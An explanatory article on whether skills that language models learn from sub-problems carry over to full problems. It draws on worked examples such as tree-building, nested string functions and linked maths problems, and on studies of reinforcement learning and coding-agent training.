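# Generalisation from sub-problems to full problems in language-model training

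## What it means for training on parts to carry over to the whole

Developers often train language models on pieces of a task because the pieces are easier to produce and check than the whole task. Generalisation from sub-problems to full problems is the extent to which the skills and behaviours a model learns from the pieces still hold when the model has to combine them. This affects how capable a model becomes for a given amount of training. It also matters for safety, because people who cannot check a long piece of work from end to end may hope to check its parts instead.

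Building a binary search tree shows the difficulty. Such a tree stores numbers so that a program can find them quickly. Each number sits at a node, with smaller numbers in the branch to its left and larger ones in the branch to its right. To insert a number, one starts at the top and goes left or right at each node until reaching a free place. Suppose a model has learned to reliably insert one number into a given tree, and now has to build a tree from the list 5, 8, 6. The 5 goes on top and the 8 to its right. The 6 is larger than 5 but smaller than 8, so it goes right at the 5 and takes the free place below and to the left of the 8.

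Every step here is an insertion, which the model can already do. But it is no longer given a correct tree at each step and has to insert into the tree it has just produced. If it puts the 8 on the left by mistake, the 6 goes directly to the right of the 5. That last insertion follows the rule, but the finished tree is still wrong because the 8 is in the wrong place.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tree-building as its running example. Its main tasks come from DSR-Bench, a set of data-structure problems that several of the same researchers introduced in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025).

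### Parts, wholes and the joins between them

The plainest reason for training on parts is cost. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, observe that reliable human supervision becomes expensive as tasks grow more complex, while models often solve the simpler components more reliably than the whole. Smaller tasks can also make it easier to design rewards and the programs that check answers, as He and colleagues note. Oversight is a similar reason, since a reviewer may be able to judge one function in a program, or one lemma in a proof, without being able to vouch for the whole.

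A sub-problem, or part, is a piece of a larger task that someone can pose, solve and check separately. Solving a full problem, or whole, requires solving several sub-problems and joining their solutions. The joining can fail even when every part is right. Shin and colleagues produced training answers for long additions by splitting the numbers into blocks, having a model add each pair of blocks, and writing the results side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 33 and 77, which give the correct answer, 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums of 33 and 105 are also correct, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the second block produces a carry that should be added to the first.

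An atomic skill is a skill that a study treats as indivisible, and a composed task needs two or more uses of such skills, with the result of one used as input to another. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. Predicting the output of `func_16(x)` takes one atomic skill, while predicting `func_15(func_16(x))` is a composed task because the model has to work out the inner result first. Researchers choose what counts as atomic. Inserting an item into a tree takes a series of comparisons, so a study could treat each comparison as the atomic skill and the insertion as the composed task.

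He and colleagues describe composed tasks with a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the later step needs the earlier one's result. The arrows never form a loop, and the final node gives the answer to the task. The shape of the graph determines which of three difficulty levels a task has.

At Level I, the model repeats one skill along a chain, for example by building a tree through repeated insertions. No step requires anything new, but the model has to stay correct for longer. At Level II, the chain combines several skills, such as insertion and deletion, so the model must also switch between them and put the output of one into the form the next one needs.

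Level III allows branches that later merge. An example is finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in the list 3, −1, 4, −2. One way is to split the list in half and solve each half. The best run on the left is 3 and the best on the right is 4, but the best overall is 3 − 1 + 4 = 6, which crosses the split. To find it, the model has to combine the best run that ends at the middle (2) with the best run that starts there (4), which it computed in separate branches. For this level, He and colleagues use a segment tree, which requires such a merge at every split. A written solution is a single sequence of text, so one branch has to come after the other, and a result needed for the merge may be far back in the text. Several steps can also be ready at once, so the model has to choose an order.

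### Four things that carrying over can mean

The claim that a model generalises to the whole can mean any of four things, and a model can do one of them without the others.

Carrying over to the whole may mean length generalisation, where a model handles more steps of a familiar kind. For example, a model that has practised chains of ten insertions into a tree can then build one from thirty. It may also mean combining familiar skills in a new way. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) test this in *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems designed to separate these kinds of generalisation. They train a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, then ask it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

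Easy-to-hard generalisation is success on harder instances of the same kind of problem after training on easier ones. In *OMEGA*, a model trains on counting the rectangles that fit inside an octagon under certain rules and is tested on a twelve-sided figure. This is easy to confuse with generalisation to longer chains of steps. Inserting one number into a tree of thirty is a harder instance of a single step, whereas inserting thirty numbers is a longer chain. In He and colleagues' composed tasks, the starting structure and the number of operations grow together, so either could cause a drop in score. Their single-operation tests at the same sizes help to separate the two effects.

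Choosing the decomposition unaided is the most demanding of the four, and many experiments don't test it because they supply the decomposition. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding on the steps and their order) from execution (carrying them out). To isolate execution, they give the model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, tell it which words to look up, and ask for a running total. A good result on this task doesn't show whether the model could have found the plan itself. The tree example has the same limit, because "insert these numbers in this order" is already a decomposition. A developer who wants a model to fix a fault in a large program usually can't give it such a list of steps.

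*OMEGA* also includes problems that require a change of strategy. For example, a model trained to list cases one by one might have to count all the cases and subtract the invalid ones. This takes more than rearranging known parts, and a model could do well on the other kinds of transfer and still fail at it.

### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

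Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on given solutions, which it learns to imitate token by token. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes the solutions itself. It attempts each problem several times, a filter discards the wrong attempts, and the model trains on the rest. Yuan and colleagues used this method to teach a model their string functions. They showed the model each function's definition while it produced solutions, then removed the definitions from the training prompts so that it had to learn what each function name meant.

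Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also starts from the model's own attempts. A program scores each one, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the program can compare the final number with the known answer; for code, it can run tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and newer methods such as *SpeCal* (2026) still build on it. For each question the model produces a group of answers, 16 in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*. The algorithm gives each answer an "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the update:

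advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes no learning signal. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes adding step-by-step supervision to GRPO, describes this problem and a second one, which is that every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. If an attempt goes wrong at step 40, GRPO also penalises the 39 correct steps before it.

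Both problems are reasons to train on parts. If a model solves a full problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, while a part that it solves half the time almost always gives a usable signal. Parts can also be too easy, since a group of all correct answers is as uninformative as a group of all wrong ones. Lambert reports that many developers keep only training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

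Models trained in this way usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. On a composed task, this reasoning can include partial results, such as the tree after each insertion. In the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1*'s development, the reward depended on the final answer and a required format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

Researchers measure what a model can reach with repeated attempts using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a fixed chance p of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass@1 of 1% on a problem therefore has a pass@64 of about 47%. In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible selections of k answers from the n would include at least one correct answer.

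Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses pass@k to estimate full-solution support, which is how often complete correct solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts. Lucky guesses inflate this estimate when few answers are possible, and a run of failures cannot show that the chance of success is zero. Qu also measures primitive coverage, which is how reliably the model performs each needed skill when given the current state and the name of the operation. Because the model doesn't have to choose the next step in this second test, it may have full primitive coverage but no measurable full-solution support.

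### What success on the parts predicts

A score on the full task is hard to interpret without an estimate of what to expect from performance on the parts. The usual estimate is the product baseline, which multiplies the success rates of the parts. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of two skills, the baseline for a task that needs both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For a chain of 100 steps at 99% each, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The composition gap is how far the actual score falls below the baseline. If the model scores 60% on the two-skill task, the gap is 21 percentage points.

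Small changes in per-step accuracy have large effects on long tasks. A model with a success rate of p per step finishes half its tasks when they are ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps long, a special case of a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from about 69 steps to about 690, though a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one point.

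This arithmetic rests on three assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues present as simplifications: each step has the same success rate wherever it falls in the chain, success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, and the model never repairs a mistake. Using rates from separate tests also requires assuming that the model performs each skill as well within the full problem as it does alone.

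Whether failures are independent matters less for short tasks than for long ones. If a task needs two skills that each succeed 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time when both skills fail on exactly the same inputs, and 80% of the time when they never fail on the same input. Dependence alone therefore cannot explain a score of 60%. The model must either perform the skills less well within the whole task or fail to combine them. For 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the same reasoning allows any score from 0% to 99%. The 37% expected under independence is then a much looser guide, and a gap between it and the measured score is harder to interpret.

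Researchers hold three main views about whether a model that learns the parts of a problem can then solve the whole. The first is that a model that performs each part reliably enough will solve the whole. The second, which Yuan and colleagues defend, is that combining skills is itself a skill, which a model acquires only when its training rewards combination. The third and most sceptical view is that models match problems to familiar patterns instead of combining skills, so success on a whole problem depends on how closely it resembles something in the training data.

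## The case that mastering the parts is enough

People who hold the first view argue that pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at combining skills, because predicting ordinary text and code often requires several at once. They conclude that if the model then fails at a long task, it probably performs one of the parts badly, and that training on that part should improve its performance on the whole task.

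The product baseline shows why the weakest part matters most. Suppose a model repairing a program finds the right file 50% of the time, writes a correct fix 95% of the time and checks it correctly 95% of the time. Its expected success rate on the whole repair is about 45%. Writing perfect fixes would raise that only to 47.5%, whereas finding the right file 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

Supporters also argue that a model trained on one kind of whole task overfits, improving at that task but not at others that use the same skills. They expect training on a broad set of parts to avoid this. Yingwei Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *Scaling Coding Agents via Atomic Skills*, using reinforcement learning to train on five coding skills at once. Their headline gain of 18.7% is an average over five atomic and five composite tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement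 carried over to whole tasks. Two other coding projects report whole-task results separately.

### Coding agents trained on parts

Both projects use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model receives the bug report and the software's code, and its changes must pass a set of tests.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, looked at how coding agents spend their effort. A coding agent is a model that searches a project, runs commands and edits files over many steps. About 70% of the agents' actions went into reasoning, exploring the project and writing code, none of which requires a working installation of the project. The researchers therefore designed four cheap training tasks around those activities:

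- finding a function from a description of what it does;
- finding the code responsible for a reported fault;
- finding everything that a given function calls;
- rewriting a function whose body they had deleted.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on 4,470 successful attempts at these tasks by stronger models. The table compares the results with those from training on whole tasks. The SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith training sets consist of bug fixes, while SWE-Play covers all three tested activities.

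| Training data | Repairing faults (%) | Writing tests (%) | Building libraries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.01 | 8.34 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 2.77 | 9.58 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 4.39 | 11.56 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 10.62 | 12.38 |
| SWE-Play | 31.2 | 16.17 | 13.95 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.86 | 13.45 |

Training on the four part-tasks improved the model's performance on all three activities and roughly matched SWE-Play. The overfitting argument also has some support, since SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made the model worse at writing tests. But SWE-smith didn't, and it produced the best score on repairs. The training sets also differ in size. In a fairer comparison with a smaller model, 500 examples of finding functions raised the repair rate from 1.8% to 12.8%, while 491 examples of complete repairs raised it to 10.6%.

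Hybrid-Gym contains no complete repairs, but its parts are much larger than inserting a number into a tree. Attempts average between 27 and 52 steps, depending on the task, and each requires the model to explore, reason and edit. In the fault-finding task, which supplies 1,978 of the 4,470 examples, the model reads a real report, finds the code, plans a repair and writes the plan into the file as a comment, leaving out only the repair itself.

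Further experiments by Xie and colleagues, on 50 of the easier faults, suggest that joining these steps matters. When they let the model put its plan in a message instead of editing a file, most of the benefit disappeared. Practice on single-file programming problems transferred poorly, and long training examples worked much better than the same number of short ones. In one case the examples came from a model that often put its reasoning and actions in separate turns. The model trained on them learned to reason without ever using its tools, and merging the turns fixed this.

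In *Kimi-Dev*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model for a fixed workflow, in which an ordinary program sets the order of the steps. The model finds the relevant files and then writes the changes, both for the fix and for tests that reproduce the fault. Reinforcement learning covered only the writing step, because the model was already good at finding files. A fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed the known tests, and a new test earned 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

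With this workflow, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it generated 40 fixes and 40 tests for each fault and submitted the fix that did best. With one fix and one test, it solved 48.0%. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded attempts by an agent, so that it could choose its own steps, and it solved 48.6%. Because the agent had only one attempt at each fault, its score is better compared with the 48.0% than with the 60.4%.

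A more useful comparison is between earlier versions of the model given the same agent training. The version that had completed the workflow training needed only 100 recorded attempts to match the base model, Qwen2.5-72B, trained on all 5,016. It was also better at the parts when working as an agent. Over three runs of the benchmark, its first complete fix was correct 605 times, against 484 for the version built on the base model. Later corrections added 113 successes for the former and 94 for the latter, so most of the improvement came from the first fix.

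This is weaker support for training on parts than it looks, because the workflow training began with about 150 billion tokens of further pretraining that included whole tasks. About 10 billion tokens of the underlying data were simulated agent sessions, in which the model searches a project, opens files, rejects a wrong one and then makes the changes that human developers made. Yang and colleagues repeated these sessions four times, so they made up more than a quarter of the total. Another 20 billion tokens showed developers' changes in sequence, with a written explanation of each. Once the agent training included 200 recorded attempts, a version that had received only the further pretraining beforehand did about as well as versions that had also gone through the later stages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the stage that contained whole tasks.

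### Why pretraining might teach combination

Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect larger models to combine skills. It treats text as a collection of passages, each requiring k skills drawn at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions, such as whom a pronoun refers to, test whether the model has understood a passage. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill.

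The argument begins with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Some of it is unavoidable, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Arora and Goyal assume that the rest, the excess loss, closely tracks the model's mistakes on the questions, so the model misunderstands fewer passages as the excess loss falls.

Those mistakes could still all involve the same few skills. Because each passage draws its skills at random, however, a large set of wrong passages will almost certainly involve many different ones. Suppose the worst share α of skills had error rates averaging β times the overall rate. Arora and Goyal rule this out when

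k × θ × D(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ)

Here θ is the share of passages that the model gets wrong. H(θ), the entropy of θ, reflects how many different sets of passages could be the wrong ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as errors concentrate on a few skills, a pattern less likely to arise by chance. If each passage requires eight skills and the model gets 10% of passages wrong, the inequality guarantees that at least 80% of skills have error rates of about 31% or less.

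To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the passages two by two. A joined passage counts as wrong if either half is wrong, so a model that fails on 5% of single passages fails on at most 10% of joined ones. Each joined passage requires 16 skills, which they group into eight random pairs. The numbers are now the same as before, and the guarantee applies to at least 80% of pairs.

Halving the error therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine with the same competence. Published scaling laws imply that making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model becomes good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three such tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most sets of eight skills. A list of 10,000 skills contains more than 10^27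 such sets, so the model could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training.

The theory gives more support to the claim that pretraining teaches models to combine skills than to the claim that training on isolated parts is enough. The training passages in the theory already mix skills, and its guarantee covers only text of the same kind. Its notion of combination is also weak, because joining two passages adds no question that depends on both. A model can therefore answer every question correctly without using one result to obtain another, which building a tree requires.

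*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. A model has to combine several randomly chosen language skills in a short text on a random topic. One request was for a text about duelling that included a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (applying what is true of most of a group to one member) and some common knowledge of physics. GPT-4's answer compared the certainty of victory to the certainty that an object will fall to the ground.

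The strictest version of the test leaves out common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text names. On this version, GPT-4's best of three attempts earned full marks on 95% of two-skill combinations, 48% of four-skill ones and 8% of six-skill ones. Llama 2 70B, an open model of the time, earned full marks on 22% of two-skill combinations and no three-skill ones. Yu and colleagues estimated that at most 0.1% of the six-skill combinations would have appeared with the given topic in a large training corpus, so nearly all of GPT-4's successes at that level were probably new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they checked only for pairs.

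*Skill Neologisms* (2026) later used the test in a setting closer to training on parts. Llama 3.2 3B learned two logical skills separately, each through its own added token, and could then write texts that showed both without having trained on them together. The base model was poor at each skill but could already write texts to given requirements, so the experiment fits the idea that a missing part was the obstacle.

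Newer models also combine skills better, though not perfectly. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only a few percentage points lower on long tasks that mix several skills than on tasks that used one skill throughout. Smaller models' scores dropped more. Some loss remained even on skills that the models performed almost perfectly alone, so weakness in the individual skills cannot easily explain it.

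### Which combinations the training has to cover

The passages in Arora and Goyal's theory mix skills at random, and real training data may be less varied. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied how much variety is necessary. They started with a stock of modules, each a block of numerical weights, and added a few together to make each small network. Each artificial task was to predict the outputs of one such network. They trained models on some combinations of modules and tested them on others.

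Larger models and more training combinations both improved the results. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, sufficiently large models explained at least 95% of the variation in the outputs for combinations they had never seen. The number of training combinations required grew more slowly than the number of possible ones. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent a general solution using a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially more. They did not prove that training will find this solution.

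The choice of training combinations also mattered. Every module had to appear in training, and results were worse when some modules appeared only rarely. The combinations also had to connect the modules to one another. If A and B appear only with each other, and C and D only with each other, the training data don't determine what A and C do together. Models trained on such disconnected groups generalised poorly even though they had seen every module. Training on each module alone would also leave the modules unconnected.

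Most of these experiments used simple networks, not language models, on synthetic data whose structure the researchers knew. Nobody has a comparable list of modules for web text, so it is hard to say which combinations pretraining covers. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh likewise found that, for vision models, the diversity of the training data mattered more than its quantity (*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, 2025).

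### Whether the models had already practised the whole

One objection to the coding results is that the models had seen whole tasks before training on parts. Kimi-Dev's further pretraining included simulated repairs from start to finish. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could solve 7% of SWE-bench Verified (35 of 500 faults) before the Hybrid-Gym training. Training on parts may have made an existing ability more reliable without teaching the models to combine anything new.

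Supporters can accept much of this, since they think pretraining already teaches models to combine skills. A developer who starts from such a model mainly needs to know what to train next, and going from 7% to 32.4% with no complete repairs in the added data is a large gain. Earlier exposure also doesn't easily explain the result of comparing 500 examples of finding functions with 491 complete repairs, because both runs began from the same model. Skill-Mix suggests that earlier practice doesn't have to include the exact combination in the test.

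This defence makes the claim depend on what the model learned earlier. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that models had to encounter a skill in combinations before they could use it in deeper, unseen ones. He et al. found that practising single data-structure operations did not reliably improve performance on composed tasks. Qu tries to reconcile such failures with the successes by measuring how often the starting model already produces complete solutions. None of the coding experiments began with a model whose pretraining lacked the relevant kind of combination, so they cannot show whether mastering the parts would be enough in that case.

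## The case that combining skills must itself be trained

Supporters of the second view think a model must learn to use one step's result as the next step's input, as well as mastering each step. They expect this skill to be general, so that after a modest amount of training on small combinations, a model should manage larger ones, including combinations of skills it has only practised separately.

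Testing this view requires skills that pretraining cannot have covered, either individually or in combination, such as the string functions that Yuan et al. invented.

### Learning to nest string functions

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned all 25 functions one at a time from about 116,000 correct solutions, and it never saw the definitions again. In the second, the researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems built from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had never practised the tested functions together, so it could not pass by remembering a combination.

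One of the functions, `func_16`, removes adjacent repeated characters, and `func_15` puts double angle brackets around each character. To predict `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, the model has to apply the inner function first, which turns `aab` into `ab`, and then the outer function, which gives `<<a>><<b>>`. In the reverse order, adding brackets gives `<<a>><<a>><<b>>`, and removing repeats then gives `<a><a><b>`, because the brackets keep the two a's from being adjacent. The model therefore has to recall what each function does, work out which comes first and use the intermediate string as the input to the second.

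The second stage used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. After practice on single functions, the model scored about 90% on them, so the product baseline was 81% for pairs and 73% for triples. The model actually scored under 25% on pairs and close to zero on anything longer. With practice on pairs, it reached 64% on pairs, and its score rose from 5% to about 30% on triples and from 1% to 15% on sets of four, although it had never practised more than two functions at once. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a lack of practice in combining skills also explains why Sun et al. found little transfer to combinations in *OMEGA*.

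The new skill weakened as more functions were combined. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function. If that rate held, the score would be 51% on triples and 41% on sets of four.

The training method mattered too. After rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, the model reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples. One possible reason is that only reinforcement learning uses failed attempts, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

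Yuan and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. One problem asked for the result of removing the vowels from `htoek`, doubling each remaining character and alternating lower and upper case. The steps give `htk`, `hhttkk` and `hHtTkK`. The model from the first stage only alternated the case and answered `hToEk`. Over half of its answers ignored the nesting in this way, and most of the rest misread it. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor rejection fine-tuning on pairs changed this pattern much. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting. The model got 28.1% of the problems right, and about 55% of its answers handled the nesting properly but got a single function wrong.

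This change is good evidence that the model had lacked something other than the individual functions, but it may have been able to combine functions before the first stage of training. That stage consisted entirely of single-function problems, and it left a model that often treated a nested problem as if it had only one function. Seeing so many single-function problems may have taught the model to stop after one, in which case reinforcement learning on pairs undid a habit instead of teaching a new skill. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

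Repeated sampling also suggests that the model gained an ability. If training had only made existing correct solutions more frequent, the earlier model should catch up when it gets more attempts. It did on single functions and pairs, but on five-function problems the lead of the model trained on singles and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for an artificial task of simplifying expressions with rewriting rules. The pretrained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve them within 16.

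### Transfer to a number game

If combining is a general skill, learning it on strings should help with other material. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player makes a target number from given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each only once. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can make 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A problem's level is how many numbers the player is given.

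None of the models received reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model fine-tuned on the string functions and Countdown's atomic skills solved about 17% of three-number problems. Adding reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others were close to zero. A model with the same practice on string pairs but no training in Countdown's atomic skills failed completely, so learning to combine skills did not make up for missing atomic skills.

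The transfer is surprising because a string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, whereas in Countdown the model has to search for the right operations. The model may have learned something broader than passing results between functions, such as working through every step before answering. It could also already solve some three-number Countdown problems, so the string practice strengthened an existing ability.

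Park, Kaur and Arora argue in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. They therefore analyse Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation that the model could reuse. Their concern also applies to the string results, because going from two nested functions to three or four involves length generalisation as well as new combinations.

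### Linking mathematics problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mathematics because more and more problems become too easy to give a learning signal as training proceeds. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems, the share it always solved rose to about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful ones. Linking easy problems together makes them hard enough to use again.

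To link two problems, a language model first gives the answer to one of them a name. In the researchers' example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the sum, now called X, is 7. The second problem is to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9)

The language model replaces the first 1 with Y and adds the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". Finding X correctly gives Y = 1 and the final answer 16p − 31. Finding only one of the two values of n, and taking X to be 5, gives Y = −1 and 16p − 35. The reward depends only on the final answer, but a mistake in the first problem nearly always makes that answer wrong. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed had the right final answer and the wrong X.

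The table compares training on the original problems with training on about 199,000 linked pairs, using the same number of updates. The first two score columns are for problems made by linking three others, a type neither model was trained on. The last two are averages over six standard tests of mathematics and other subjects.

| Model | Linked triples, original training (%) | Linked triples, pair training (%) | Standard tests, original training (%) | Standard tests, pair training (%) |
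|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.3 | 69.4 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.4 | 73.7 | 31.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1 | 80.4 | 37.5 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.5 | 78.4 | 29.2 | 39.7 |

The 30B model gained the most on the standard tests, but part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, because original training had left it well behind the 14B model. The 4B model still averaged 30.3% with only 12,000 linked pairs, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more problems.

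Two control experiments show that the link itself matters. When Xu and colleagues placed the same pairs of problems side by side without connecting them, the 4B model averaged 24.8%, below the 28.1% from original training. When they supplied the value of X instead of having the model work it out, the average was 28.0%.

They also tried a curriculum, training the 4B model on single problems, then pairs, then triples. Its average rose from 28.1% to 34.4% and then 36.4%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it rose from 23.3% to 33.0% and then 37.9%. Each stage also added training, so the order of the problems may not explain the whole gain. Starting with triples did no better than starting with pairs (29.8% against 30.3%, with 12,000 problems each).

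These results show that practice on small combinations is useful well beyond string functions. They are weaker evidence that combining is a separate skill, because the models could already combine. After original training, the 4B model solved 40.3% of the linked triples, which corresponds to about 74% on each problem if the three succeed independently. Raising that to 89% would produce the new score of 69.4% even if the model became no better at joining the problems. Testing the model on the same component problems separately would show how much of the gain came from solving them better and how much from joining them better.

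Practice on ordinary problems can also improve performance on linked ones. Xu and colleagues compared a 1.5B model with a version given further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The further-trained model scored 2.3 points higher on a set of single problems and 6.6 points higher on linked problems. Supporters of the first view would expect something like this.

### A formal account of what the model has to learn

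*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* describes mathematically two things a model needs: skills, which transform a result, and routing, which determines what each skill receives. In a three-step string problem, for instance, the third function might receive only the first result, or the first and second results joined. A model that can apply every function correctly can still fail by passing one of them the wrong string.

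In the paper's Hierarchical Latent Selection Model, a written solution is the product of hidden choices arranged in layers. Choices in the upper layers determine the plan, within the limits set by the problem statement. Those below select the routing and skills, and the lowest layer produces the words. A language model is trained only on the problem and the words, so it has to recover the hidden choices.

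A first theorem gives conditions under which the text is enough to identify those choices. Different choices must affect the text in different ways, and each choice must occur in varied contexts. Suppose that every algebra solution in the training data translates a problem into two equations and then solves them by substitution. The text would not show that these are two separate steps. If some solutions use elimination after the translation instead, the translation can be recognised as a reusable step.

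A second theorem, on new combinations, requires a "local witness" for each place where choices meet, meaning that the same local arrangement occurred somewhere in training. If every such arrangement in a new problem has a witness, the pieces can fit together without contradiction. Roughly, a model that has seen A feed into B and B feed into C has seen enough to build a chain from A to C. This resembles the finding by Redhardt et al. that the combinations used in training have to connect the modules to one another.

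Supervised fine-tuning often supplies a single standard solution to each problem, which leaves skills and routing bundled together. Reinforcement learning can separate them, because the model's own attempts vary. Suppose a particular choice appears in a share p of the model's attempts, the success rate is Δ higher with it than without it, and the overall success rate is r. The choice is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by

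p(1 − p)Δ ÷ r

For example, if a model routes a result correctly in 20% of attempts, and succeeds in 50% of those but only 10% of the others, its overall success rate is 18%. About 56% of the successes then include correct routing, so training on the successes makes correct routing more frequent. If the model never routes the result correctly, there is no correct routing to reinforce. This may explain two findings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems achieved nothing unless earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Shin and colleagues found no correct attempts to reward on five-function strings without a similar warm-up.

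The paper's experiments used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and ten kinds of routing. After supervised fine-tuning on triples, Llama solved 4.8% of new problems with four functions. Adding 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the atomic skills alone raised this to 14.8%, while 300 steps on triples instead raised it to 42.6%. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning problems. Returning them as single-function problems did little for longer combinations, but returning them inside combinations restored much of the lost performance.

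The theory's theorems concern what the training data determine, but don't guarantee that a language model will learn it. They also don't directly account for Yuan and colleagues' best result, in which the tested functions had never appeared together in training. If a local witness has to involve the same functions, those problems had none. The model must have learned something more abstract, such as how to pass any function's output to any other.

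### How far string functions stand for real skills

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real skills have less definite boundaries than their functions. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that strings also pose a difficulty of their own. Rahmani tested a model trained to predict the values of a program's variables after each line. The model averaged 95.3% on the 15 string functions that Rahmani kept when it applied them one at a time. That gives a product baseline of 79% for five nested functions, but the model scored 25%. On functions that act on numbers, lists and other kinds of data, it solved all 70 five-function problems.

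Rahmani attributes the difference to how the text is split into tokens. The two characters `-.` form one token on their own, but in `a-.-.b` the characters are grouped differently and that token doesn't appear. Each string function can change the grouping again, which makes the next step harder. This may help explain why the Llama model's scores still fell with length after it had learned to handle nesting, since most of its remaining errors were in single functions. It doesn't explain why the model had earlier ignored the nesting altogether. The perfect scores on other data don't show that a model can combine skills without being trained to, because Rahmani's model had been trained on recorded runs of whole programs.

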